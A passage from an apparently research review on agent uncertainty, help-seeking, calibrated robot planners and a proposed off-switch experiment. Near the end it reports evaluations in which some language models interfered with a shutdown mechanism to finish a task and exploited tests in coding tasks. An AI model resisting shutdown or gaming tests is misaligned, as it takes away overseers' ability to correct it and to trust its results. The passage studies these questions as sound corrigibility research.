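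The agent's uncertainty was about its next move, and it was confidently pursuing the wrong goal. The researchers also trained controllers on the new levels to decide when to ask, which would be impossible in real use. A controller given the screen asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was in view and never when it wasn't. One given only the agent's internal features asked more often when the coin was absent, which suggests that the features did not represent the coin. Reward-model heads on frozen features have the same weakness.

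In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) repeated this kind of test with 23 methods in 19 simulated environments, where agents met unfamiliar tasks and could hand control to an expert. No method was best in more than three environments, and asking the expert for help at random, with a tuned probability, was among the most successful. In 15 environments, controllers given the raw scene did better than those given only the agent's internal features or action probabilities. Danesh and colleagues conclude that agents trained only to act alone don't seem to acquire easily extracted uncertainty information.

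### Robots with calibrated confidence

Robot planners built on language models come closer to using calibrated beliefs. *KnowNo*, a 2023 system, forms a set of actions that should contain the right one with a chosen probability, and the robot asks for help if the set contains more than one action. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) explains the calibration. The designer scores how poorly the model rated the correct action in each example, then sets the cutoff for including an action at a high quantile of those scores. With 99 examples and an allowed error rate of 10%, the cutoff is the 90th lowest score. The guarantee requires new situations to resemble the examples, and *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that this assumption is less plausible when a robot acts over many steps.

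*CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) shows how the choice of confidence estimate changes what a robot does. A language model classifies an instruction as clear, ambiguous, infeasible or unsafe, and a rule then picks the response with the lowest expected loss. The loss is 20 for executing an unsafe instruction, 1 for asking about a clear one and 2 for asking about an unsafe one. If an instruction is 90% likely to be clear and 10% likely to be unsafe, the expected loss is 2 for executing it and 1.1 for asking, so the robot asks. It executes the instruction only if the chance that it is clear is above 18/19, or about 95%.

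One estimate of whether an instruction was clear came from ten sampled answers. Calibration gave the same probability to every instruction that all ten answers called clear. For two of the six model configurations, this probability was too low, so the robot never executed a clear instruction. Adding graded scores for ambiguity, infeasibility and risk fixed this. On household instructions, the combined estimate had an average loss of 0.28, compared with 0.57 to 0.83 for three simpler approaches, and the robot executed none of the 142 unsafe test instructions. In two new settings, the combined estimate's advantage was statistically significant in only 9 of 18 comparisons. The experiments tested decisions about text, with no physical robot.

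This is the closest test of how calibration affects asking, but the uncertainty is about the type of instruction. The model has no distribution over the rewards the person might want it to pursue.

### The missing off-switch experiment

No published experiment appears to have varied the calibration of a deep network's reward posterior and measured whether the agent defers, asks for help or accepts being switched off. The closest evidence comes from simulations in which researchers specified the agent's beliefs by hand. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied how uncertain a robot was. Milli and colleagues varied which features of the reward a robot knew about and measured how often it obeyed.

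Shutdown tests on real models have studied causes other than uncertainty about the goal. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) describes evaluations in which some language models interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, and tries to change such responses by altering a small model's internal activations. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) rewrites the goal to include accepting updates. In coding tasks that models could pass only by exploiting the tests, the new goal stopped them from trying to avoid shutdown, though they still exploited the tests about as often as before. *The Veto Variable* mentions another approach, an agent that is neutral between longer and shorter runs, which would also need no uncertainty about its goal.

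Researchers could build most of the missing experiment from existing parts. They could take AssistanceZero, add an off switch and a small penalty for each question, and use temperature scaling to make its predictions of the person's plans more or less confident. With this penalty, the off-switch game predicts that the assistant will abruptly stop asking once its confidence passes a threshold. Researchers would therefore need to test several confidence levels to find the threshold, and measure the assistant's calibration at each one.
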